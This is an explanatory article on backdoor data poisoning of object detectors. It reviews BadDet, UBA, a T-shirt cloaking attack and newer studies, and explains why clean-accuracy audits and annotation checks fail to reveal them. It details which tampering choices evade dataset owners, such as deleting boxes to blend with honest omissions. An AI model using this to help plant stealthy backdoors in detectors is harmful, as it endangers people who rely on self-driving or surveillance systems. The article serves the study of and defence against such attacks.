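# Detecting Poisoned Training Data in Object Detection Datasets: Why Standard Accuracy Audits Miss Backdoors

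## Object detection, backdoors and what a dataset audit checks

Object detection is the computer-vision task of finding the objects in an image, drawing a box around each one and naming its class. Self-driving cars, surveillance cameras, traffic monitors and robots depend on it. Object detectors, the models that perform this task, learn from training images in which someone has already marked the objects. Many developers take these images from public datasets or pay others to mark them.

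A person who can alter a small part of the training data can plant a backdoor, which is a learned rule that makes the detector misbehave when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is in view and work normally otherwise. For example, the detector might miss a person carrying a particular printed patch but still detect everyone else in the picture. Developers usually accept a dataset or a detector because it scores well on ordinary test images, which do not contain the trigger. Researchers developed most other checks for simpler models, and it is still partly unclear how well they work on detectors.

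### Boxes, overlap and average precision

For each object it finds, a detector outputs a rectangular box, a class name and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The annotation of a training image has almost the same form. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a family of backdoor attacks on detectors, describes it as a list with one entry per object, each holding the class and the coordinates of the box's top-left and bottom-right corners. A street photograph with two cars and a cyclist has three entries. A detection annotation can go wrong in more ways than the single label an image classifier gives a whole picture, because an entry can have the wrong class, have the wrong corners or be missing. When an entry is missing, the annotation contains no incorrect value for a reviewer to notice.

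To score a detector, an evaluator has to decide which predicted boxes match which true ones. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a true box is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the predicted box is 40 pixels off, the figures are 6,000 and 14,000, and the IoU falls to 0.43. With the common threshold of 0.5, the closer box counts as a hit and the other as a false detection.

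Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are hits, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Both depend on how much confidence a box needs before it counts, so the evaluator ranks the boxes by confidence and works down the list. Suppose the test images contain four people and the detector outputs five "person" boxes:

| Confidence | Hit? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
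|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Here recall rises in three steps of 0.25, at precisions of 1, 1 and 0.75, which gives an area of about 0.69. The exact figure can vary slightly because benchmarks smooth the curve differently. The fourth person, whom the detector never finds, adds nothing to the area. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP values over all classes. If the detector's only other class is cars, with an AP of 0.81, its mAP is 0.75. Papers often print this as 75%, and write mAP@.5 when the IoU threshold is 0.5. For a detector, "clean accuracy" normally means mAP on test images without a trigger. In an accuracy audit, the auditor accepts the dataset or the model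 because that number looks normal.

### Poisoning, backdoors and honest mistakes

Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change what a model learns. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning groups poisoning by the attacker's goal. Availability poisoning makes the model worse on everything, and NIST notes that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal it. Targeted poisoning changes the output on a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance. Backdoor poisoning makes the model fail when an input contains a trigger, which the attacker can later add to any input. NIST credits the first backdoor poisoning attack to Gu and colleagues, who in 2017 used a small patch as a trigger for image classifiers.

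Backdoored detectors can fail in more ways than backdoored classifiers. *ODPure* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors from detectors, distinguishes misclassification (the box is right but the class is wrong), disappearance (the detector misses an object) and generation (it reports a "ghost" object that isn't there). Some authors call disappearance "cloaking". Chan and colleagues also separate triggers that change the class of one nearby object from triggers that change every object in the image. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an attack called Detector Collapse, in which a single backdoor can produce all three effects across a whole scene.

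The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered, so 100 poisoned images in a set of 10,000 make a rate of 1%. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. If 200 test images show a person with the trigger and the detector misses that person in 180 of them, the ASR is 90%. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) say that someone attacking a classifier wants both clean accuracy close to that of a model trained on untouched data and an ASR above some threshold. A dataset owner can measure clean accuracy directly but cannot measure the ASR without the trigger, which the owner does not have.

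In a single image, an ordinary annotation error, such as a missed pedestrian or a van marked as a truck, can look like poisoning. Scattered errors lower the quality of the data, but they don't coincide with any particular pattern in the images, so the detector has no rule to learn from them. When poisoning changes the annotations, the wrong ones coincide with the trigger. In clean-annotation poisoning, the boxes and class names all match what a human sees in the image.

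NIST uses the term evasion for attacks made only at test time, in which the attacker alters the input so that a model trained without tampering gets it wrong. A printed patch held up to a camera can be either an evasion attack or the trigger of a backdoor, and an onlooker could not tell which. Evasion leaves nothing in the training set for an audit to find. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data.

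### The attacker, and where tampered data gets in

In the usual threat model, the attacker can alter some of the training data but does not control training. Chan and colleagues assume an attacker who alters a small portion of a dataset's images and annotations, releases the result on the internet and has no access to the training process. Qi and colleagues allow the attacker to know the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the defences the victim might use, and to alter up to half the dataset, but not to control training or the place where the model later runs. The defender can do anything with the data once it arrives, including training extra models only to inspect it.

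This excludes people who supply a backdoored model or tamper with the training code. Those are real risks, which NIST treats separately, but even a perfect audit of the dataset would not detect them.

The attacker also has to get the trigger in front of the camera, which can be easy with detectors. In *AutoDetect*, the Dutch research organisation TNO's study of military detectors, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) consider it improbable that an opponent could inject digital noise into a well-guarded military system, but quite conceivable that one could fix a printed patch to a tank or a building.

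The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in joint guidance with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies in the United States, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes how attackers can poison web-scale datasets. Many of these datasets are lists of web addresses rather than collections of files, so whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what later downloaders receive from it. The agencies estimate that buying enough of a dataset to poison it effectively often costs roughly $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. Attackers can also edit sites maintained by volunteers, and a malicious edit may enter a published snapshot before anyone reverts it. The agencies cite an analysis in which attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia.

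Those figures are for datasets of text and captioned images, and they apply only partly to object detection. Detection datasets also need bounding boxes, which are usually drawn after the images are collected, so an attacker who controls only the images is limited to clean-annotation poisoning. NIST considers that setting more realistic, but says it typically requires more poisoned samples. When annotation is outsourced, a contractor may control the boxes but not the images. Qi and colleagues say that automation and outsourcing make it difficult to supervise dataset creation strictly. Insiders can access both the images and the boxes, which is why the joint guidance tells organisations to protect data against them as soon as it arrives.

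Developers also download public datasets, which include both the images and their bounding boxes. Liezenga and colleagues report that this practice is spreading from civilian to military work, because building a detector without open datasets or pretrained models is extremely slow and sometimes impossible.

### The checks a dataset owner can run

An owner who suspects poisoning, or simply wants to rule it out, has roughly seven options:

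- Clean accuracy: train a detector on the data and measure its mAP on trigger-free test images.
- Looking at images: have people go through the dataset, or a sample of it, for strange patches and objects.
- Annotation checks: search for boxes that are missing, misplaced, badly sized or wrongly named.
- Pixel anomaly search: run software that flags image regions unlike normal picture content.
- Feature analysis: compare the vectors of numbers (features) by which a trained model represents the images, and look for a group that stands apart.
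- Behaviour of a trained detector: change the images in controlled ways and flag those on which its detections respond unusually.
- Trigger search: work backwards from a trained detector to a pattern that would reliably make it fail.

Looking at the images is the obvious first check, but hardly anyone inspects every image in a large dataset. Liezenga and colleagues consider full manual inspection infeasible in most cases, and some tampered images would pass it anyway. Software therefore does most of the remaining checking, and it can miss poisoned samples or flag clean ones. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned samples that a check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags by mistake. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 images contains 100 poisoned ones, and a check has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 90 poisoned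 images and 495 clean ones. Only about one flagged image in seven is poisoned, so the flagged images still need a good deal of sorting, and the check misses ten poisoned images.

NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. For example, if every photograph of a fire engine in a dataset also shows a ladder, a model may come to rely on the ladder even though nobody planted it. Each check therefore depends on an assumption about the attack, for instance that the trigger looks foreign or that poisoned images cluster together, and misses attacks that don't fit that assumption.

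Most of these assumptions also come from work on classifiers. NIST says that most backdoor defences target image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* notes that many of these defences assume an image has one label, which fails for a street scene with thirty objects. *BadDet+* (2026), itself an attack paper, describes backdoors in object detection as relatively unexplored, with even fewer effective mitigations than attacks.

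### Official guidance and known cases

Official bodies now agree that organisations should test their training data, but they say much less about how. NIST's taxonomy describes data sanitization, which means removing poisoned samples before training, and reports that it works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data than against stealthy attacks. The joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommends verifying datasets before ingesting them, using cryptographic hashes, recording provenance, detecting anomalies, and sanitizing the data before every training run. Hashes are useful, but they only prove that a file has not changed since somebody computed the hash, so a file that was already poisoned will still pass. The agencies say that precise methods for filtering web-scale data are impractical to prescribe for now, and call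 such filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

ETSI (2025), the European telecommunications standards body, has come closest to setting a rule. Its standard EN 304 223, adopted in December 2025, requires developers and data custodians to apply "checks and sanitisation" to data, but doesn't specify a method or a passing threshold. A firm that measured mAP and removed corrupt files could probably argue that it had met this requirement. The standard's documentation requirement may be more useful. ETSI expects that the discovery of poisoned public data is "likely to occur after training (if at all)", so it requires developers to document where they got such data and how they use it. It recommends recording at least the source and the date, so that developers can check whether they used a source later reported as poisoned.

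In the United States, NIST's preliminary draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) proposes that organisations verify the integrity of training data and give its provenance as much weight as the origin of software and hardware. NIST held working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026 and lists its status as reviewing comments. The project page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, with "SI" standing for super intelligence.

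All this guidance anticipates a problem that has no known public case in object detection outside research. The real poisonings that NIST lists affected Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, Google's Gmail spam filter at about the same time, and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three kept learning from new data after release, which gave outsiders an opportunity to poison them that they would not have with a detector trained once on a fixed dataset. NIST also considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over the training process. This is somewhat reassuring, but backdoors in detection datasets may have gone unreported, because an owner who checks only mAP would be unlikely to notice one.

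## BadDet: patch poisoning and what the accuracy score shows

In 2022, Chan and colleagues planted four kinds of backdoor in two widely used detectors to measure how little an owner would notice. They compared ordinary mAP with the detectors' behavior when the trigger was present. The trigger was a small chessboard patch pasted digitally into the images, and the main experiments targeted the "person" class.

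### Four kinds of tampered annotation

Each attack pairs the patch with a different error in the annotation.

- A false object appears: the attacker adds an entry, a "person" box around a patch where there is nobody.
- One object gets a new name: the patch sits on an object, such as a car, and the attacker changes the class in that object's entry to "person". The corners of the box stay correct.
- Every object gets a new name: a single patch in the corner of the image goes with a change to every entry, so two cars and a cyclist become three people.
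- An object disappears: the patch sits on a person, and the attacker deletes that person's entry.

In all four cases the annotation no longer matches the picture, so a reviewer who compared the two carefully could find the error. The detector is trained to reproduce the annotations and has no independent way to check them. The easiest way for it to fit the altered ones is to learn to associate the patch with the changes.

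### Results on VOC and COCO

Chan and colleagues tested two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, training each on PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 object classes, and on COCO, which has 80. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. YOLOv3 predicts boxes and classes in a single pass.

BadDet counted a false or misclassified object as a success for the attacker only if the detector's confidence was above 0.5 and the box overlapped the right place with an IoU above 0.5. An object counted as vanished if the detector's confidence in it dropped below 0.5. Confidence usually dropped much further, from an average above 0.75 without the patch to below 0.22 with it.

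Each cell below gives clean mAP, then ASR, both in percent.

| What the trigger does | Poisoning rate | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object appears | 10% | 69.6 / 98.1 | 38.6 / 95.4 | 78.7 / 98.3 | 54.1 / 95.8 |
| One object renamed | 30% | 67.2 / 88.2 | 36.1 / 62.8 | 74.8 / 75.7 | 53.4 / 59.4 |
| All objects renamed | 30% | 66.4 / 61.5 | 35.3 / 47.4 | 73.2 / 75.7 | 52.4 / 48.5 |
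| Object disappears | 20% | 76.7 / 67.3 | 36.9 / 80.0 | 78.2 / 55.3 | 53.9 / 57.4 |

The disappearance tests used a larger version of VOC, so the VOC figures in the last row can't be compared with those above them.

Adding a false object was the easiest attack to teach, with an ASR above 95% in every case. The other attacks worked less often, but a detector that misses more than half of the people carrying a patch is still dangerous. When Chan and colleagues showed patched images to detectors trained on clean data, fewer than 5% of the people disappeared from the output, so the patch does not work simply by covering part of the person.

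These poisoning rates are high. When 30% of the training images carry the chessboard patch, anyone who looks through a few dozen of them would probably notice it. The table is therefore better evidence about the accuracy score than about how well an attack could stay hidden overall.

Some attacks did lower clean accuracy. With the same detector and dataset, mAP was 1.7 to 5.5 points lower after renaming every object than after adding a false object. The higher poisoning rate may explain part of this gap, but renaming one object used the same 30% rate and lowered mAP less in all four comparisons. A likely reason is that the single patch in the corner can be far from the objects it renames. The detector has to connect the two across the whole image while also training on many ordinary-looking cars and dogs labeled "person".

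Chan and colleagues describe the "overall testing utility loss" as growing by less than 10% compared with clean models, which is a loose bound. *BadDet+*, the 2026 attack paper, gives more exact baselines for renaming one object, because its experiments repeated that attack on newer detectors. On COCO, mAP fell from 39.2 to 36.1 for FCOS, a one-stage detector, from 37.0 to 35.0 for Faster R-CNN, and from 50.4 to 46.1 for DINO, a detector built on a transformer. (These figures average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so they aren't comparable with the ones in the table.)

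A drop of four points is substantial, and researchers in object detection publish papers about much smaller gains. But the owner of a poisoned dataset sees only the second number in each pair. To get the first, the owner would have to train the same detector on a clean copy of the data, which the owner doesn't have. Published results show what a given detector usually scores on COCO, but no such results exist for a private collection of warehouse or street images, so 46.1 looks like a good score.

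Owners can also inherit a backdoor without having any poisoned data of their own. Chan and colleagues trained detectors on poisoned COCO, then continued training them on clean VOC images, as many developers do with downloaded models. The false-object backdoor survived with an ASR of 92% to 94%, and the disappearance backdoor with 51% to 63%. The renaming backdoors mostly faded, to between 14% and 18%. An audit of the VOC images would not have revealed any of these backdoors, because those images were clean. Chan and colleagues also proposed Detector Cleanse, which looks for triggers in the images a finished detector receives. Liezenga and colleagues have since replicated patch poisoning on military vehicles.

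### Why a clean test set cannot reveal the backdoor

The main reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a share *q* of the test images contain the trigger. The detector scores *C* on images without the trigger and *T* on images with it. The overall score is then

score = (1 − *q*) × *C* + *q* × *T*

An ordinary test set doesn't contain the trigger, so *q* is zero and the score equals *C*, whatever the value of *T*. A clean detector with *C* = 75 and *T* = 75 and a backdoored one with *C* = 75 and *T* = 0 both score 75.

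A larger test set doesn't help, since a million trigger-free images only measure *C* more precisely. Nor would a few accidental triggers. If one test image in a thousand happened to contain the trigger, complete failure on those images would lower the score from 75 to 74.925. (Strictly, mAP is not a weighted average over images, because the evaluator pools the detections from all images into one ranking per class. The result for *q* = 0 is still exact: if there are no triggered images, no detection from a triggered image enters any ranking.)

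Many owners make a test set by holding back a random part of the dataset they received. If that dataset is poisoned, some test images will contain the trigger, but their annotations will also come from the attacker. If the attacker has deleted the entry for a person with a patch, a detector that misses this person agrees with the annotation, and a clean detector that finds the person is scored as making a false detection. Chan and colleagues ran essentially this test on YOLOv3 with the disappearance backdoor. Scored against the attacker's annotations, its mAP was 53.6 on triggered COCO images, compared with 53.9 on clean images. To reveal the backdoor, test images need to contain the trigger and have annotations from someone other than the supplier of the training data.

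### Room for a second rule

A high accuracy score on clean data would be some evidence against a backdoor if a detector had to lose ordinary accuracy to learn one. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) studied when this trade-off occurs in binary classifiers, which are simpler than detectors. They describe a backdoored model as "learning two classifiers in one", so the trade-off depends on whether the model has enough capacity to learn both.

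Suppose a classifier receives three numbers, computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃, and answers "yes" if the sum is positive. If *x*₃ is zero in all ordinary data, the weight *w*₃ has no effect on the answers for that data. Training on clean data therefore gives no reason to prefer one value of *w*₃ over another, and no test on ordinary data can reveal which value the model has. If a trigger sets *x*₃ to 1, a large enough *w*₃ makes the classifier answer "yes" to every triggered input, while its answers on ordinary data stay the same.

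Manoj and Blum measure this spare room as memorization capacity. This is roughly the largest number of separate groups of inputs, all absent from ordinary data, for which the model could learn any combination of answers without making any extra mistakes on ordinary data. In the example, the capacity is at least one. If ordinary data varies in only *s* of *d* dimensions, a classifier of this type has a capacity of at least *d* − *s*.

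They prove that, in their setting, a backdoor is possible if this capacity is at least one for the triggers available to the attacker, and impossible if it is zero. A capacity of *k* allows *k* backdoors at once. They also show that success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. In a very large dataset, the poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor can be a tiny fraction of the total, so a low poisoning rate does not by itself show that the dataset is safe.

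Clean accuracy would work as a check in some cases. If the classifier can draw only a flat boundary through the origin, and ordinary data fills the space around the origin, then any shift in the boundary causes errors on ordinary data. The memorization capacity is zero, and an attacker can't change the model's answers without lowering its clean accuracy. In a related result, Manoj and Blum show that a linear classifier with a strict limit on the size of its weights can't fit its training data perfectly if enough poisoned examples are added, so a failure to fit the data is a warning sign.

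Modern detectors are far from this situation. The versions of DINO tested in *Order Matters* (2026), a paper on detector design, have about 47 million parameters, and photographs of streets and kitchens are a tiny part of all the images those parameters could tell apart. The theorems don't cover detectors, which output many boxes and never reach zero error. They also concern what a model could learn, which a particular training run might not achieve. Still, the measurements by Chan and colleagues roughly match what the theory suggests. Learning a second rule often lowers accuracy only slightly, and lowers it more when the rule is harder to separate from the ordinary task.

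Manoj and Blum also prove that, under similar assumptions, learning a model that resists backdoors is about statistically equivalent to filtering the poisoned examples out of the training set. This is one argument for searching the data directly, as most of the audits in later sections try to do.

### How much mAP varies anyway

Two training runs on the same data produce different detectors with slightly different mAP, because the initial weights and the order of the images depend on a random seed. Whether this variation hides the small drops caused by a backdoor, as people often argue, depends a great deal on the dataset.

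Scores vary very little between training runs on COCO, which has a large training set. In *Order Matters*, four detectors, each trained three times, had standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.15 points. *Variable-Granularity Tokenization for High-Resolution Object Detection* (2026) reports a similar 0.09 for VisDrone, a set of drone images, and on that basis treats 0.15 points as the smallest difference worth claiming between two three-run averages.

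Results vary more in other setups. In *ScopeMamba-YOLO* (2026), three runs of a YOLO-type detector for small objects in aerial and satellite images scored 50.5, 50.0 and 49.8, a standard deviation of 0.34. *Foundation Model Priors Enhance Object Focus in Feature Space* (2025) gives scores of 46.9, 46.7 and 47.4 for detectors adapted from clear to foggy street scenes. In *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025), five runs on the Cityscapes street dataset had a standard deviation of 0.82.

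The difference between two runs has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of a single run. If a single run's standard deviation is 0.1 points, two clean runs will usually score within 0.3 points of each other; if it is 0.82, they will usually score within 2.3 points. These figures are rough because three or five runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely.

Scores can vary widely between runs on very small datasets. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a paper on adapting models with a few examples, found a standard deviation averaging 28% of the mean score across eight datasets. On a lacrosse image dataset, the same method scored 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2 with three different seeds. An owner who saw mAP halve on data like this would have no particular reason to suspect tampering.

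Compared with these figures, the two-to-four-point losses from renaming objects on COCO are far too large to be chance. A newer attack, *CIS-BA* (2025), lowered clean mAP on COCO by less, at most 0.9% at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and at most 0.4% averaged over stricter thresholds. Its developers conclude that a user could hardly identify the backdoor from a performance evaluation alone. *DETOUR* (2026), however, reports that three older attacks originally developed for image classifiers lowered the clean mAP of the transformer-based detector DETR by 4% to 5% on average.

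Random variation often hides the damage, but some backdoors lower accuracy enough that an owner with a clean copy of the dataset could measure the drop by training several detectors on each version.

### When even a triggered test looks normal

Even an owner who somehow obtains the trigger and adds it to the test images, keeping the correct annotations, may miss the backdoor if they look only at mAP.

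Chan and colleagues ran this test for their disappearance attack. With YOLOv3 on COCO, AP for "person" fell by more than half, from 75.3 on clean images to 32.1 on triggered ones. The detector's mAP went from 53.9 to 53.5.

The reason is that the attack affected only one of the 80 classes in the average. A fall of 43.2 points in one class lowers the mean by 43.2 ÷ 80, or about 0.5 points. The same calculation comes close to the measured change in all four tests:

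| Detector and dataset | AP for "person", clean images | AP for "person", triggered images | Drop ÷ number of classes | Measured change in mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 76.6 | 27.1 | 49.5 ÷ 20 = 2.5 | 76.7 to 74.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 56.8 | 11.2 | 45.6 ÷ 80 = 0.6 | 36.9 to 36.1 |
| YOLOv3, VOC | 76.8 | 51.0 | 25.8 ÷ 20 = 1.3 | 78.2 to 77.0 |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 75.3 | 32.1 | 43.2 ÷ 80 = 0.5 | 53.9 to 53.5 |

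The small mismatches come from rounding and from slight changes in the other classes. Even if YOLOv3 had missed every person in every triggered COCO image, its mAP would have fallen by less than one point, because mAP weights every class equally. "Person" gets no extra weight for being the most common class in the dataset and probably the one that matters most to a self-driving car.

The averaging problem mainly affects attacks on a single class. When the trigger renames objects of every class, triggered mAP drops sharply. For YOLOv3 on COCO, it fell from 53.4 to 9.8 when each patch renamed one object, and from 52.4 to 24.3 when one patch renamed them all. An owner who has triggered images can avoid the averaging problem by checking AP for each class, which the evaluation software already computes. On clean images, though, neither per-class AP nor mAP measures the backdoor's effect, because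 there are no triggered detections.

### Counting objects one by one

The ASR figures have weaknesses too. *BadDet+* re-measured several earlier attacks and found that many were less effective than their published results suggested.

For renaming attacks, the usual ASR counts a success whenever the detector reports the attacker's class on the triggered object. But a detector can put two boxes on the same object. If it reports a car as both "person" and "car", the ASR counts a success even though the correct detection is still in the output. *BadDet+* therefore adds the true detection rate (TDR), the share of triggered objects that the detector still finds under their correct class. A fully successful renaming attack has a high ASR and a TDR near zero.

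In the re-measurement on COCO, the renaming attack from the 2022 paper had an ASR above 99% with all three detectors. Its TDR was 75.9% for FCOS, 58.3% for DINO and 44.7% for Faster R-CNN. So with FCOS, at least three quarters of the triggered objects received both names.

The result depends on the detector and the dataset. On traffic-sign images with the trigger in fixed positions, the TDR of the same attack was 85.7% for Faster R-CNN, 5.8% for DINO and 3.1% for YOLOv5. DINO and YOLOv5 therefore rarely detected the correct class. In photographs of real signs with a physical trigger attached, Faster R-CNN still detected the correct class 99% of the time.

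These findings are hard to reconcile with the original ones. The 2022 Faster R-CNN's mAP on triggered COCO images could hardly have been as low as 5.3 if the model had kept reporting the correct classes with high confidence. The two studies used different triggers, software and test procedures, which may explain the difference, but neither paper establishes whether they do.

One difference in procedure matters for any audit that uses triggered images. Earlier tests often put the trigger on every eligible object in an image at once, whereas the re-measurement made a separate test image for each object, with the trigger on that object alone. A photograph of five people becomes five test images, and the result for each depends on whether the detector still finds the person with the trigger, regardless of what happens to the other four.

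For disappearance attacks, the same procedure replaces triggered mAP with the share of triggered objects that the detector no longer finds. mAP can stay high when many objects vanish, as the averaging example shows, and it can also collapse when most objects are still detected. *BadDet+* reports that UBA, an attack meant to hide objects of any class, lowered the mAP of FCOS to 4.9 on triggered COCO images, although only 28.7% of the objects had vanished. The detector was producing duplicate and misplaced boxes, which count as false detections. If every correct box has two wrong ones ranked just above it, precision stays at about one third throughout the ranking, so AP is only about 33% even though the detector finds every object.

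The researchers who did the re-measurement also argue that poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to plant a backdoor in a detector. When they raised the poisoning rate, the older disappearance attacks either improved little or seriously reduced clean accuracy. With the renaming attack, FCOS and Faster R-CNN still produced some double detections even at a poisoning rate of 100%. They conclude that disappearance attacks need control over the training process as well as the data.

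Their own results don't entirely support such a strong conclusion. They tested a version of the disappearance attack that deletes the entries of triggered objects from any class, whereas the 2022 attack targeted only one class. On COCO, it hid 35% of triggered objects from FCOS, 40% from Faster R-CNN and 97% from DINO. Clean mAP for that DINO detector dropped from 50.4 to 38.0, which an owner who knew roughly what score to expect would notice. On traffic signs, however, the same kind of poisoning hid 94% of objects from DINO and lowered clean mAP by only three points. They also introduce an attack that controls training, so they have some interest in showing that simpler attacks fall short. The evidence seems to justify calling the simpler attacks unreliable, but not harmless.

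### A T-shirt as the trigger

The best evidence that data poisoning can be enough comes from Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*. Their trigger was a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, bought online for about $3.50. They supplemented the VOC training data with 502 photographs in which the person wearing the shirt had no box, and 50 more taken in difficult conditions such as poor light. The 502 photographs made up about 3% of the training set, far below the rates in the 2022 experiments.

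Clean accuracy was almost the same with and without the poisoned images:

| Detector | Clean mAP, untampered data | Clean mAP, poisoned data | Clean AP for "person", untampered and poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 86.19 | 86.14 | 89.20 and 88.70 |
| YOLOv4 | 85.15 | 86.29 | 89.75 and 89.86 |
| CenterNet | 76.50 | 76.53 | 81.34 and 82.14 |

Two of the three backdoored detectors scored higher than their clean counterparts. Ma and colleagues attribute this to extra training on clean images, though the random seed may also have contributed. The last column shows AP for the class under attack, and an owner checking AP class by class would have seen nothing unusual there either.

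They then filmed people wearing the shirt in places including offices, corridors, a car park entrance and a crowded sports court. Averaged over the 16 main videos in which the bear was visible, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 97.9% of frames and CenterNet in 98.9%. These rates varied little with who wore the shirt or how many other people were in view, and the detectors still found everyone else.

The backdoor was also quite specific. When the wearers walked away from the camera, showing the blue shirt but not the bear, a backdoored detector missed the person in only 5 of 661 frames. For three other blue shirts with different pictures, the miss rates were 0%, 0.4% and 14.5%. A tester who happened to include people in blue T-shirts would therefore probably have found nothing, or at most a weakness that looked like an ordinary flaw.

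The attack mostly failed on Faster R-CNN. Trained on the same poisoned data, it missed the wearer in only 14.3% of frames on average, and two videos with rates above 80% account for most of that average. Ma and colleagues think this is because of the two-stage design. During training, the first stage learns what background looks like from a random sample of regions without a box. A person with no box is one of very many such regions, so the sample seldom includes that person. When they also gave the attacker control of the training process, the average rose to 94%, and clean mAP was again about 79.8 for both the clean and the backdoored detector.

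For Faster R-CNN, this study's results match those of *BadDet+* in suggesting that poisoned data alone may not be enough. Chan and colleagues did make Faster R-CNN miss 67% to 80% of patched people in 2022, but with a poisoning rate of 20%. The two later studies disagree about one-stage detectors, possibly because their tasks differed. Ma and colleagues hid a single class with one distinctive shirt that covers much of a person's body, whereas *BadDet+* tried to hide objects of any class with a small square.

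The study's 11,000 or so video frames amount to far fewer independent tests, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. All the main results are for a single shirt design, and the study doesn't report how much clean mAP varies between runs. Still, an accuracy audit would be very unlikely to catch these backdoors, because the largest difference between a clean and a backdoored detector was 1.1 points, and the backdoored detector had the higher score.

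## Align, UBA and ShrinkBox: what annotation checks can and cannot find

In most of the attacks described so far, the annotations contradict the images, so someone who compares the two might notice the tampering. How well that works depends on what the attacker changed and how many honest mistakes the dataset already contains.

### Boxes of zero size

The easiest case for a checker comes from Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*. Their attack, usually called UBA, aims to hide any object that carries a small white patch, whatever its class. In the altered annotations, the entry for such an object keeps its class and center but has a width and height of zero. Luo and colleagues tested three detectors on COCO at a poisoning rate of 5%:

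| Detector | Clean mAP, untampered data | Clean mAP, poisoned data | Triggered mAP, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 36.9 | 10.6 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 40.0 | 39.0 | 7.7 |
| TOOD | 41.7 | 41.1 | 13.5 |

They give no ASR, and the low triggered mAP overstates how many objects vanished, as the later re-measurement in *BadDet+* showed.

Luo and colleagues argue that the attack would get past human inspectors because annotators often miss objects anyway. This is plausible for someone looking at boxes drawn on the images, since a box of zero size is invisible. But a script that checks whether every width and height is positive would find all of these boxes in seconds. A software fault might leave a few in a clean dataset, but not thousands, all on objects with a white patch.

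If the attacker deletes the whole entry instead, the script finds nothing. The object is left without a box, which looks just like an ordinary omission.

### How many honest mistakes a dataset contains

Researchers who design attacks disagree about whether a missing box would stand out. Luo and colleagues think omissions are too common to arouse suspicion. Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, say a human inspector can easily notice that the number of boxes doesn't match the number of objects. Neither group tested this on reviewers, but recent measurements of ordinary annotation errors mostly support Luo and colleagues.

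The most thorough measurements come from *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), for which crowdworkers re-annotated four widely used datasets, including the 5,000 validation images of COCO. At least 11 people judged each object's class. The table gives the errors in the original annotations as a percentage of the number of original boxes. The last three columns count only clear cases, meaning objects at least 40 pixels high on whose class the annotators largely agreed.

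| Dataset | Missing boxes, all objects | Missing boxes, clear cases | Misplaced boxes, clear cases | Wrong class, clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 44.1 | 7.3 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| KITTI | 57.4 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Cityscapes | 8.4 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 0.1 |

The figures for all objects partly reflect different labeling conventions. COCO sometimes uses one box for a whole group, and KITTI, a set of street scenes, has regions that its annotators left unlabeled on purpose. The clear omissions are a safer basis for comparison. The COCO images have 2,685 of them, or about one for every two images.

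If an attacker deleted the box of one clearly visible person in 1% of those 5,000 images, this would add 50 omissions to the existing 2,685, and less than 2% of the missing boxes would be malicious. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attacker would add 250 omissions, still under 9% of all missing boxes. An owner who counted the omissions would have no reason to find the number unusual, especially since different counting methods produce such different totals.

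The same COCO images contain only 98 objects that are clearly labeled with the wrong class, so adding 50 malicious ones would make them about a third of all such errors. Changing class names is therefore much riskier for an attacker than deleting boxes, at least if the owner checks the classes.

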